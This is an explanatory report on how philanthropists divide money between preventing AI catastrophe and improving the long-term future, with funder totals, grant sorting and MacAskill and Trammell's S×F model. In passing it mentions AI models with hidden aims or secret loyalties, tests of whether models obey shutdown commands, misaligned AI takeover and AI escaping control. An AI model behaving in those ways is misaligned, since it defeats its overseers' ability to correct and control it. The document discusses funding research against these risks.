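# Dividing philanthropic money between preventing AI catastrophe and improving the long-term future

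## The two aims and the funders who must choose between them

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence comes to do most of the work that now needs people, and institutions adjust. Some philanthropists expect much of it to happen within the next few years, and they have to divide their money between two aims. One is to lower the chance that the transition ends in a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The other is to improve the world that follows if there is no such catastrophe. Some projects serve both aims, most serve mainly one, and donors disagree about which aim should get the next dollar.

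Funders use the phrase "AI transition" for changes of different scales. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, writes about changes to jobs, firms and states that every country will go through differently. Others mean the arrival of superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything, and a century of technical progress in a decade.

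The first reason given for thinking the coming years are unusually important is that transformative AI may arrive soon. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that began by directing one couple's fortune and now advises other donors too, is raising its AI spending steeply. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, citing fast gains in capability, AI agents that write software, and unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies. The writer is unsure of the dates, but thinks most of the work would be worth doing even on a slower timeline.

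Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, points out that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos can already break into computer networks on its own, and that forecasters expect models that can help build catastrophic bioweapons over the next few years. Another worry is about decisions that later generations could not undo. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, warns in its *Request for Proposals* that society may soon make lasting choices, "deliberately or not", about the place of AI systems within it. The extreme outcome is usually called lock-in, in which particular values, laws or holders of power become very hard to change for a very long time.

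### Survival work and flourishing work

Survival work lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy nearly all the future's value. The catastrophe could be extinction, or a permanent loss of human control that everyone lives through. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research non-profit Forethought, counts as failures to survive both a pandemic that kills everyone and a takeover by a "valueless superintelligence" that leaves people alive but with no say. By that definition, a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would count only if civilisation never recovered.

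Flourishing work raises the value of the future given that no such catastrophe occurs. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill lists some candidates: preventing a few people from concentrating power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values as well as a willingness to accept correction, and improving decisions about outer space and the rights of digital beings. His *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* adds the effects of AI persuasion on how people reason. His target is viatopia, his term for a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral outlooks can thrive, and society makes its big decisions reflectively. He wants society to find its own way from there to a very good future, rather than have funders pick a utopia and build it. Work to prevent futures full of suffering also belongs under flourishing, because someone survives in those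 futures.

In the SF model, MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell calculate the expected value of the future by multiplying the probability that humanity survives (S) by the expected value of the future if it does (F).

Two grants show what the money buys. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $2,937,000 for a benchmark, a standard set of tasks that researchers led by Percy Liang at Stanford University can use to measure the cybersecurity capabilities of AI agents. The grant notice, *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, lists it under potential risks from advanced AI. A high score gives a developer or government reason to hold a model back or guard it more closely, but the test lowers risk only if somebody acts on the score. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a similar project at SecureBio, a biosecurity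 non-profit, which tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

In biosecurity, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.5 million in 2025 for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA so that manufacturers don't unknowingly supply parts of a dangerous pathogen. The money came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the third, far larger example, Coefficient Giving approved $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend.

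On the flourishing side, the best-developed field is digital minds, which studies whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that count morally, and what society should do if they might. Longview's *Digital Sentience Fund* supports the non-profit Eleos AI and researchers at New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, who develop assessments of models and guidance for the companies that build them. The field is very young, and its first large dedicated funding call came in 2025, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*. In the 2026 follow-up call, Longview expected typical grants for applied work to start between $50,000 and $2 million.

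Tools for collective deliberation are a second kind. Packard Foundation's *The Change Org Charitable Foundation* (2026) records $250,000 over twelve months for an AI tool that would give policymakers a fuller picture of public opinion, as part of a project on citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to deliberate on policy. One such tool won't alter the long-run future, but a funder could hope that methods like it spread before the largest decisions about AI come up.

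Space is the hardest area to illustrate with a grant. Flourishing funders are interested in who will own or govern resources beyond Earth, but hardly anyone studies this. In its profile *Space governance*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that 400 to 500 people worked directly on space governance at the time, and that fewer than five researched it with the far future in view. The closest example of a grant for such research is the $103,000 in general support that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Forethought in 2025. Forethought's fundraising page, *Research on how to navigate the transition to a world with superintelligent AI systems*, lists scoping out strategy and policy work on space among its plans for 2026, so at most part of that money goes to space. Most existing space programmes address other questions. Secure World Foundation's *2026 Space Sustainability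 Research Fellowship*, for instance, funds research on private firms' part in governing space safety and traffic, which is useful now but has little bearing on who ends up with the resources.

### Sorting grants that serve both aims

Funders seldom label their grants in these terms. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists grants by round, donor and recipient, and most entries give the purpose as general support. A funder who wants to know its own split has to sort the grants itself. In most cases, it can do this by asking whether most of a grant's expected good would come from changing S or from changing F, regardless of the grant's topic or the donor's motive.

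A second grant about space came from Carnegie Corporation. Its *Council on Strategic Risks* (2025) records that in December 2025 Carnegie paid for a year of talks among diplomats and technical experts to strengthen the Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The subject is space governance, but the danger is a nuclear first move, so S accounts for most of whatever the grant does for the long-run future. Packard's grant falls under F, though Packard classifies it under democracy and rights.

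Work to prevent an extreme concentration of power is the hardest to classify. Forethought studies AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI systems to seize a state. MacAskill puts this work under flourishing because people would survive such a coup, and the future may still be worth something under the rulers' values, however bad. A funder who thinks a permanent dictatorship would waste nearly everything of value should put it under survival instead, and more careful definitions won't resolve that disagreement. A single project can also serve both aims. Forethought plans both policy proposals against coups and technical methods to audit AI models for secret loyalties, and the audits might also expose a model with hidden aims of its own, which would raise S. Work to widen access to power can also serve both aims. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application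 Announcement* describes a "fairness" track of $2 million to $4 million, partly for diversity of representation in power over AI governance, and most of that would work through F.

Work on AI character can affect both survival and flourishing. Developers choose what personality and principles a model should have, and often publish them in a specification. An honest and restrained model is less likely to seize control, which helps survival. The same model may also advise governments for decades, where its ethical judgement would affect flourishing. A grant to test whether models obey shutdown commands belongs with survival, while a grant to work out how a model should discuss contested moral questions belongs with flourishing.

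Forethought is interested in whether deals with AI systems could reduce the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI. Given that purpose, the work is mostly about S, though it resembles digital minds research because it involves offering an AI something it wants in return for cooperation. A careless grant aimed at flourishing could also lower S. Longview worries that excessive public sympathy for AI models could block steps that reduce risk, and it wants applicants who understand how digital minds bear on catastrophe.

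How a project is labelled affects whether it gets funded. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, according to the grants platform Manifund. Applicants with borderline projects therefore have a reason to describe them as survival work, and a funder that sorts projects by applicants' own descriptions will probably count too many in that category.

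### Two easy confusions

People often call survival work the near-term option because the danger is near, but its benefits have no end date. Averting an extinction in 2031 would save everyone alive that year and allow all later generations to exist. Flourishing work may be just as urgent, because early rules about AI or space could become locked in during the same few years.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University who studies philanthropy, said in a July 2026 debate, printed as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money*, that much of any supposedly evidence-based bet on events 300 years away is guesswork. This is a bigger problem for flourishing work, because the case for it depends more on the distant future. Survival work also benefits people alive now, who would pay a great deal not to die, and Forethought's MacAskill grants that special obligations to the present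 generation usually favour it.

Its focus on the long-run future also separates flourishing work from charity for people alive today. The OpenAI Foundation gave $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States in December 2025, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a call that Coefficient Giving opened in 2026 for $10–30 million of work to make advances in AI serve human health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Both programmes may do a lot of good, but neither aims to improve the long-run future, so a donor who counted grants like these as flourishing work would overstate its spending on that aim.

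### Where the money sits, and what the next dollar does

Large donors seldom pay a research group directly. In the United States the money usually goes first into a legal vehicle, and the choice of vehicle affects how soon anyone can use the money. A private foundation, typically created by one donor or family, must pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year. A foundation with $1 billion must therefore pay out roughly $50 million a year, and it can last indefinitely if its investments earn more than that. A public charity, which normally has many supporters, has no such minimum. A donor-advised fund is an account held at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when the money goes in and can recommend grants years later, because the law sets no yearly payout.

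In the Asterisk debate, Reich called donor-advised funds a scandal, partly because the institution holding the account earns fees for as long as the money stays there. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich accepted roughly 15 to 20 percent as the industry's figure but noted that nobody publishes the rate for each fund. Both may be right, because a minority of accounts that pay out quickly can raise the average while others pay out nothing.

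The OpenAI Foundation's legal form affects how much it must give away. Berger described it as technically still a public charity but suspected it would eventually become a private foundation, which would make it subject to the 5 percent rule. The foundation had pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026. Reich observed that it could lawfully keep this pledge by moving the money into a donor-advised fund, even if none of it reached a project. Berger doubted that the foundation would think it was allowed to do this.

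An allocator is an organisation that decides which grants to make with other people's money, however that money is held. Coefficient Giving and Longview are allocators. Longview's public and private funds and its advice to donors have together supported more than 50 projects on catastrophic and existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It gathers applications, independent assessors recommend grants, and donors such as Tallinn pay for them, in some cases through a donor-advised fund. Reich thinks allocators solve a problem he often meets among rich people in Silicon Valley, who want to give effectively, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid employing a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three.

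A funder's choice of allocator largely determines how the money is split between the two aims, because allocators have their own priorities. EA Funds, for example, says its new Transformative AI Fund will concentrate on catastrophic risk, and expects only a small minority of grants to go to flourishing futures and digital sentience.

Funders need to estimate marginal return, which is the good done by the next dollar, rather than the average good done by all the dollars so far. Suppose the first $10 million spent on testing AI models for dangerous abilities reveals most of the serious ones, and the next $10 million mostly repeats the same tests. The average return on the $20 million would still look respectable, but another dollar would do almost no good.

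Praise for an organisation is weak evidence about what more money would do for it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gives out other donors' money through Manifund, thought highly of Forethought's work when he supported it. But Forethought already had money in hand, so he expected his grant to make fast growth somewhat more comfortable and did not consider it critical. He gave anyway because he had found nothing better to fund and thought it unhealthy for every donor to insist on being the last resort.

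The marginal return on either aim depends on what other funders do, how fast the money goes out and who is available to use it. A funder therefore has a run of decisions to make, and this order saves the most backtracking:

1. Find out where money goes now, and so which gaps remain.
2. Compare what is at stake in S and in F, and how far money could move each.
3. Decide whether to put everything into the better-looking aim or spread it.
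4. Choose a spending rate, the share of capital to give away each year.
5. Judge whether questions about values need funding now or can wait for people, or AI systems, better able to answer them.
6. Test whether the organisations and researchers in each field can use more money well.
7. Set a budget, along with the conditions for changing it.

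## Finding out where the money goes now

A funder choosing between survival and flourishing needs to know what other funders already pay for. The public figures are easy to misread because donors announce money at different stages. A pledge is a stated intention, which the donor can usually take back. A commitment is a decision to make a particular grant, often paid in instalments over several years. The recipient can spend the money only once it has been paid. News reports often don't distinguish between these stages, although for the largest funder the totals differ by billions of dollars.

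| Funder | Pledged or planned | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for the same work | No separate figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience, with no end date; at least $1 billion for all programmes in the year from March 2026 | $1 billion in the eight months to December 2026 | About $41 million in 2025; several hundred million dollars in 2026 |
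| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $14 million to $28 million for the 2026 main round | $34.92 million in 2025; $63.64 million in the 2026 main round | No separate figure |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $350 million in 2026, if the pace of the first half holds | Over $60 million in 2025; about $177 million in the first half of 2026 | No separate figure |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $100 million in 2026 | About $30 million in 2025 | No separate figure |

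The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. Longview, for instance, mostly advises donors who may also give through other channels.

### What the main funders are doing

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of survival work. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Its biosecurity grants, which it counts separately, grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million so far in 2026. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Alexander Berger (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total for 2025, across all causes, at over $1 billion, including more than $200 million from other donors. The AI work took about a third of the 2025 total.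 Berger also writes that Good Ventures is eager to give faster.

Grants can cover several years, so a billion dollars committed in 2026 doesn't mean a billion dollars spent that year. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together that is about $138 million in commitments but only about $58 million a year in spending. To estimate how crowded the field will be in 2027, a newcomer should count the instalments still due on earlier grants as well as new grants.

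The OpenAI Foundation has far more money and has given away much less of it. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). About $140.2 billion of this was equity and the rest was rights to shares. The foundation granted about $41 million that year, roughly one four-thousandth of those assets. The chair of its board later promised at least $1 billion over the following year (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). By December 2026 the foundation had approved that much in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a summary of New York Times coverage.

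Only part of that billion is for preventing catastrophe. Taylor names four areas: life sciences and curing diseases, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community programmes. AI resilience includes biosecurity and the safety of AI models, which count as preventing catastrophe, but it also includes the effects of AI on children. The $25 billion pledge covers both AI resilience and curing diseases, with no stated split. An Alzheimer's programme could take most of it, so it would be a mistake to count even half of the pledge as money for preventing catastrophe.

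The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026 came to more than twice the top of its forecast because Moskovitz joined as a donor. Tallinn was the only donor in 2025, when the total was $34.92 million according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). In the list of 2026 grants, Tallinn's amounts add up to almost the same, $34.1 million, and Moskovitz's to $29.0 million. The fund's money used to be largely independent of Moskovitz and Tuna, but nearly half of this round was not. The fund's own assessors still made the recommendations.

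About $9.0 million of Tallinn's share is marked in the list as what appear to be matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only as other donors give to the same organisation. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has $775,000 from Tallinn outright and up to $1,426,000 more in apparent matching pledges. Some of the $63.64 million may therefore never be paid.

Tallinn also supports survival work outside the grant round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's sister company is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections in which leading AI companies would check one another for security risks before a model's release. Tallinn will put in at least $5 million.

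Longview and Macroscopic Ventures publish less. Longview says it more than doubled its giving in 2025, and the running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of that year to $266 million by June 2026. The $350 million in the table is an extrapolation that doubles this half-year increase, and it could easily be wrong if one large donor gave early. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit founded in 2019, and its plan for $100 million in 2026 comes from one of its job advertisements. It works on AI misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and AI welfare, and also gives to animal welfare.

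### Sorting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants

It is hard to tell from these totals how the money is split between the two aims. The best place to look is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, because it gives every recipient and amount, and because the fund's name includes flourishing. The list's 115 entries for 2026 add up to $63.1 million, about half a million dollars less than the announced total.

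Nearly every entry is listed as general support, so the grants' effect on S or F has to be judged by what each organisation mainly does. The sorting also needs two extra groups, one for organisations that serve both aims or whose work is unclear, and one for grants whose benefits are mostly unrelated to either aim.

| Group | Grants | Amount | Share | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly survival | 70 | $44.5 million | 70.5% | Lightcone Infrastructure, Atlas Computing, METR |
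| Mainly flourishing | 10 | $2.2 million | 3.5% | Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, Center on Long-Term Risk, AI & Democracy Foundation |
| Mixed or unclear | 24 | $12.5 million | 19.8% | Oath Technologies, Effective Institutions Project, Foresight Institute |
| Neither | 11 | $3.8 million | 6.1% | Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, Less Death, Center for Open Science |

Survival work therefore gets about twenty dollars for every dollar that clearly goes to flourishing. The ten flourishing grants total less than Lightcone's $3.7 million grant. The other seven flourishing grants went to the AI Objectives Institute, Goodheart Labs (for AI-written notes that add context to social media posts), the Technical University of Munich's Civic Machines Lab, the Meaning Alignment Institute, the European Center for Not-For-Profit Law, the Windfall Trust and a Berkeley workshop on AI and public feedback.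 The 2026 list doesn't include Forethought, which the fund supported in 2025, or Eleos AI.

The uncertain group is large enough to change flourishing's share of the money substantially. Oath Technologies is to receive almost $3.0 million for a purpose not given in its entry. The Effective Institutions Project, with $2.2 million, tries to improve how powerful institutions make decisions. Its grant counts as survival work if better decisions mainly help governments avoid disasters, or as flourishing work if they mainly help governments choose well afterwards. Moving that one grant into flourishing would double flourishing's share to 7.0 percent. Moving the whole uncertain group would raise it to 23.4 percent, which is surely too high, since several of these organisations do some safety research.

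Some of the grants counted as flourishing could be counted as survival work instead. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning tries to make AI models care about others, including animals. If a compassionate model is also less likely to harm people, part of the benefit comes through S. The Center on Long-Term Risk works to prevent futures full of suffering, partly by studying conflict between AI systems, and such a conflict might also kill everyone. Counting both as survival work would leave $1.4 million for flourishing, or 2.2 percent.

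The $1.3 million grant to the AI Futures Project is the most debatable one to count as survival, because the project writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop that cover small groups seizing power as well as AI escaping control. PauseAI Global, which received $1.5 million, campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. A pause would mostly help by making catastrophe less likely, but a reader who thinks society would use the time to settle moral questions might count some of that grant as flourishing.

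The longevity grants are also hard to classify. Two organisations that hope to lengthen human life, the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation and Less Death, are to receive $2.1 million between them, almost as much as the whole flourishing group. Longer lives may well be part of a flourishing world, but the benefit goes mainly to people alive today, and AI may take over much of this research within a few decades, so the grants will probably have little effect on the long-run future. A funder who disagrees would count them as flourishing, which would raise that group's share to 6.9 percent.

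The two donors differ as well. The flourishing group took 5.6 percent of Tallinn's money and only 1.0 percent of Moskovitz's.

### Who has a budget for flourishing work

Few funders set money aside for flourishing in advance. Longview does, through its Digital Minds Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness track comes close. Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its priorities but doesn't publish how much that area gets. EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund expects to support some flourishing work but has no fixed amount for it.

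The two largest funders are missing from that list. In its 2026 update, Coefficient Giving describes teams for technical safety, AI policy, biosecurity, and planning for transformative AI arriving within a few years, but no programme for flourishing. None of the OpenAI Foundation's four areas is aimed at improving the long-run value of the future either.

By a rough estimate, flourishing gets about 4 percent of the money. If a third of Macroscopic's planned $100 million goes to AI welfare and Longview spends $20 million a year on digital minds, then with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $2 million, flourishing gets about $55 million. The Macroscopic and Longview amounts are guesses, and probably generous ones. Survival gets about $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity commitments and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's survival grants. Flourishing's share would be even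 smaller if the survival grants made by Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation were included.

This is good evidence that the field is neglected, but not that the next dollar would do more good there. A field can also be small because it has few good projects or, as in space governance, few people to run them.

A restriction at Good Ventures may explain some of the gap. In 2025, its money reportedly could not fund MacAskill's kind of work, which would cut flourishing projects off from the largest donors in the field. It is hard to tell from outside whether this still holds. Moskovitz gave $155,000 to the Center on Long-Term Risk and $142,000 to Compassion Aligned Machine Learning through the 2026 round, so there is no complete ban on funding work that might count as flourishing. But the list credits these grants to Moskovitz personally, so it is unclear whether Good Ventures would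 have made them. They are also very small compared with the $29.0 million total. Coefficient Giving also gets over $200 million a year from other donors, so it could support flourishing projects even if Good Ventures declined to.

On this evidence the restriction seems to hold in practice, though perhaps not as a strict rule. A donor considering a large grant to Forethought should ask Coefficient Giving directly whether Good Ventures can fund the work. If it can't, the donor would be paying for work that nobody else is likely to fund, but if it can, the grant may only lead Good Ventures to give less.

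### Estimating the money from AI companies

All these budgets may soon look small. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, argued in a Substack essay that fortunes made in AI would produce a third great wave of American philanthropy.

1. Add up the charitable assets of three groups: the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. According to The Next Web, Ransohoff put these at roughly $370 billion.
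2. Assume that the owners give away 10 percent a year.
3. Multiply the two, which gives $37 billion a year.

Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes annual giving as "at least" $37 billion, because it could be much higher. In the debate that Asterisk printed in July, Reich mentioned $50 billion or even $100 billion a year as the upper end. To give $100 billion from $370 billion of assets, donors would have to give away 27 percent in a single year. At the assumed 10 percent, they would need $1 trillion of assets.

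Ransohoff wrote before Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each, so we can now redo the first step with a market price. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have said they will give away 80 percent, or about 1.34 billion shares in all. For employees, *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate of $23 billion in pledged stock and $53 billion in matching gifts from the company, both at $95 a share. Together, these imply about 800 million shares.

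Since May, Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, into a new pool called the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The table shows each pool's value at the offer price, at the closing price on November 23, and at $120, which is close to the share price on December 4 after a steep rise. For the OpenAI Foundation, the table uses the end-of-2025 value in all three cases.

| Billions of dollars | At $83 | At $87.64 | At $120 |
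|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 167 | 167 | 167 |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | 112 | 118 | 161 |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and company match | 66 | 70 | 96 |
| **Ransohoff's three groups** | **345** | **355** | **424** |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 70 | 74 | 102 |
| **All four pools** | **415** | **429** | **526** |
| Given away each year at 10 percent | 42 | 43 | 53 |

Ransohoff's figure of $370 billion is reasonable. If the 10 percent assumption is right, including the new fund raises the yearly figure to between $42 billion and $53 billion.

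The total could be higher. OpenAI was recently seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The foundation received about 26 percent of the company in the October 2025 restructuring. If it still held that share, its equity would be worth about $325 billion at the target valuation, and the four pools would total about $710 billion with Anthropic at $120. However, new investors will have diluted the stake, and no one has yet paid the target price. The table also leaves out Moskovitz and Tuna's own early stake in Anthropic, which Pollard reports they moved into a non-profit in 2025 without disclosing which one.

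### Why the true figure could be far lower or higher

Berger thought Ransohoff's numbers were reasonable as orders of magnitude, and in the Asterisk debate offered a similar estimate of about $400 billion in assets and $40 billion a year. But Berger warned that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single figure suggests, because the money depends on the value of two volatile companies. The pledges by Anthropic's founders show how fast the numbers can change. Sataua (2026) estimated in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the pledges were worth nearly $80 billion in October 2026, at the last private price. Six weeks later they were worth about twice that, and they could fall just as quickly.

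The pledges may also come to less than the founders now intend. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't settled the amounts, the timing or the recipients. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. Canelakes points out that the Public Benefit Fund has no announced timetable for payments. Very little of this money will reach anyone before the middle of 2027, and Berger expected the early years to be the hardest to predict.

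Reich mainly doubted the 10 percent. In earlier waves of wealth, the rich gave away about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, even while publicly talking about giving more. Applied to the $429 billion in the middle column, that rate comes to $4 billion to $6 billion a year, about a tenth of the headline estimate. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the historical rate is a share of rich people's whole fortunes, and most of them had promised nothing, while the four pools consist of money set aside or pledged for giving. But much of that money is still in personal or company accounts, and Reich thinks tax advisers will steer a lot of the rest into donor-advised funds and family foundations.

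The OpenAI Foundation's record so far supports Reich. It committed a billion dollars in eight months, a rate of $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its assets. If it paid out the 5 percent required of private foundations, and Anthropic's pools were paid out at 1.5 percent, the total would be about $12 billion a year. That would still exceed what the Gates Foundation spends, and it seems a sensible low estimate for planning.

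Reich also saw reasons for a far higher figure. Many of these donors expect AI to bring great abundance within ten or twenty years, after which charity will have fewer uses, and many want to prevent a catastrophe before then. Donors who do both have a strong reason to give everything away soon. Spending the $526 billion evenly over five years would take about $105 billion a year. Adam Nash, who runs the donor-advised fund company Daffy, told Pollard that AI workers are already giving. He expects this younger generation to move faster than earlier ones, though Daffy gains from his saying so.

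It is unclear how much of the money would go to survival or flourishing work. Anthropic's recent gifts mostly serve other purposes: $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for research on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers at charities. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending. Employees seem interested in global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Berger expects historically large increases in money for AI safety, but also expects most of the new donors to decide for themselves, with well under half of the money following advice from groups such as Coefficient Giving.

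Even a small share would change both fields. If 5 percent of $43 billion went to the two aims together, they would gain about $2.1 billion a year, roughly twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. On the low estimate of $12 billion, they would gain $600 million. If the new donors split their money as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did in 2026, with 3.5 percent clearly going to flourishing, work on flourishing would gain between $21 million and $75 million a year.

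## Comparing what is at stake in survival and in flourishing

Flourishing work gets about 4 percent of the money that goes to the two aims. Whether that is too little depends partly on how much value each aim could add to the future. Most of the debate about this starts from MacAskill and Trammell's SF model, which has a single equation:

V = S × F

V is the expected value of the long-run future, S the chance of surviving this century, and F the value expected given survival.

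### How the model works

MacAskill and Trammell derive the equation in Forethought's *Supplement* to its essays on better futures.

1. Separate the futures in which civilisation survives this century from those in which it doesn't. Futures without survival count as zero, so V is the chance of surviving this century multiplied by the value expected after that.
2. Nearly all the value lies much further ahead, so a civilisation that reaches 2100 and dies out soon afterwards adds almost nothing. V therefore also depends on the chance of surviving the later centuries.
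3. Assume that nothing we do now changes that later chance. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same number and can't affect which option is best, so it drops out.

MacAskill and Trammell score futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They place the best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile, so things would go better only one time in ten thousand. They set the scores in between by comparing futures with gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. By their definition, civilisation fails to survive if something happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a score within 0.001 of zero.

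The third step is the most debatable. When Forethought launched the essays on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2025, the commenter JackM objected that surviving one century isn't enough. Another commenter, Arepo, considered an annual risk of 0.2 percent typical, which would give civilisation about a one in seven chance of lasting a further thousand years. MacAskill replied that later risk lowers the value of both kinds of work equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He added that work to reduce that risk, such as making people's decisions wiser, would mostly look like flourishing work anyway. Arepo disagreed, arguing that settling other planets would also reduce the risk and has little to do with wisdom.

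### The 36-to-1 calculation

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the model with S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own estimates and give V = 0.08. He then compares what we would gain by solving each problem completely.

- If survival were certain, V would be 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. The loss from not surviving is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- If every surviving world reached the best feasible future, V would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. The loss from not flourishing is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

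Dividing 0.72 by 0.02 gives 36. On these numbers, raising F from 10 percent to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe this century.

For other values, the ratio is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S). Flourishing is the larger problem when this ratio is above 1, and survival is the larger problem when it is below 1.

| | F = 0.01 | F = 0.1 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
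| S = 0.2 | 25 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| S = 0.5 | 99 | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| S = 0.8 | 396 | 36 | 4 | 0.44 |
| S = 0.95 | 1,881 | 171 | 19 | 2.1 |
| S = 0.99 | 9,801 | 891 | 99 | 11 |

More is at stake in flourishing than in survival when S is greater than F, and the ranking reverses when S is less than F. Forethought estimates that flourishing has between 1.9 times (with S at 0.65 and F at 0.5) and 9,801 times as much at stake as survival. MacAskill and Trammell settle on a ratio of about 100.

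The ratios are so high partly because they compare the gains from solving each problem completely. If S is 0.99, only one percentage point of risk is left to remove. Comparing a one-percentage-point increase in F with the same increase in S gives a ratio of S divided by F, which is 8 in MacAskill's example instead of 36, and 99 in the most extreme case instead of 9,801. By either measure, improving flourishing gains more than improving survival only when S is greater than F.

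Some readers thought MacAskill's view of S was too hopeful. Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, argued in the comments on Forethought's launch post that people become more pessimistic the longer they study the problem, and that estimates of the risk of disaster below 10 percent aren't credible. Arepo suspected a selection effect, since people who reject the arguments for doom have little reason to stay in the field or publicise their views. Ben West pointed out that MacAskill's example already assumes a 20 percent risk.

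Herd may be right about the risk, but a lower S wouldn't reverse the ranking by itself. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 percent and F were 0.1, flourishing would still be a problem nine times as large as survival. S would have to fall below 10 percent for survival to be the larger problem, and few published estimates are close to that. The philosopher Toby Ord put total existential risk this century at 16 percent. MacAskill cites lower figures, 4 percent from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1 percent from a survey of expert forecasters, but these cover only extinction and so exclude AI takeovers that people survive. Most of the disagreement about scale is therefore about F.

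### Why the larger problem may not deserve the next dollar

A single grant can make only a small change in S, which is worth F × ΔS, or a small change in F, which is worth S × ΔF. With MacAskill's numbers, a grant that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 19.9 percent adds 0.0001 to V. A flourishing grant of the same size would have to raise F by 0.0125 percentage points to match it. Survival is the better use of money if a dollar raises S more than eight times as much as it raises F, even though flourishing is the larger problem by a factor of 36.

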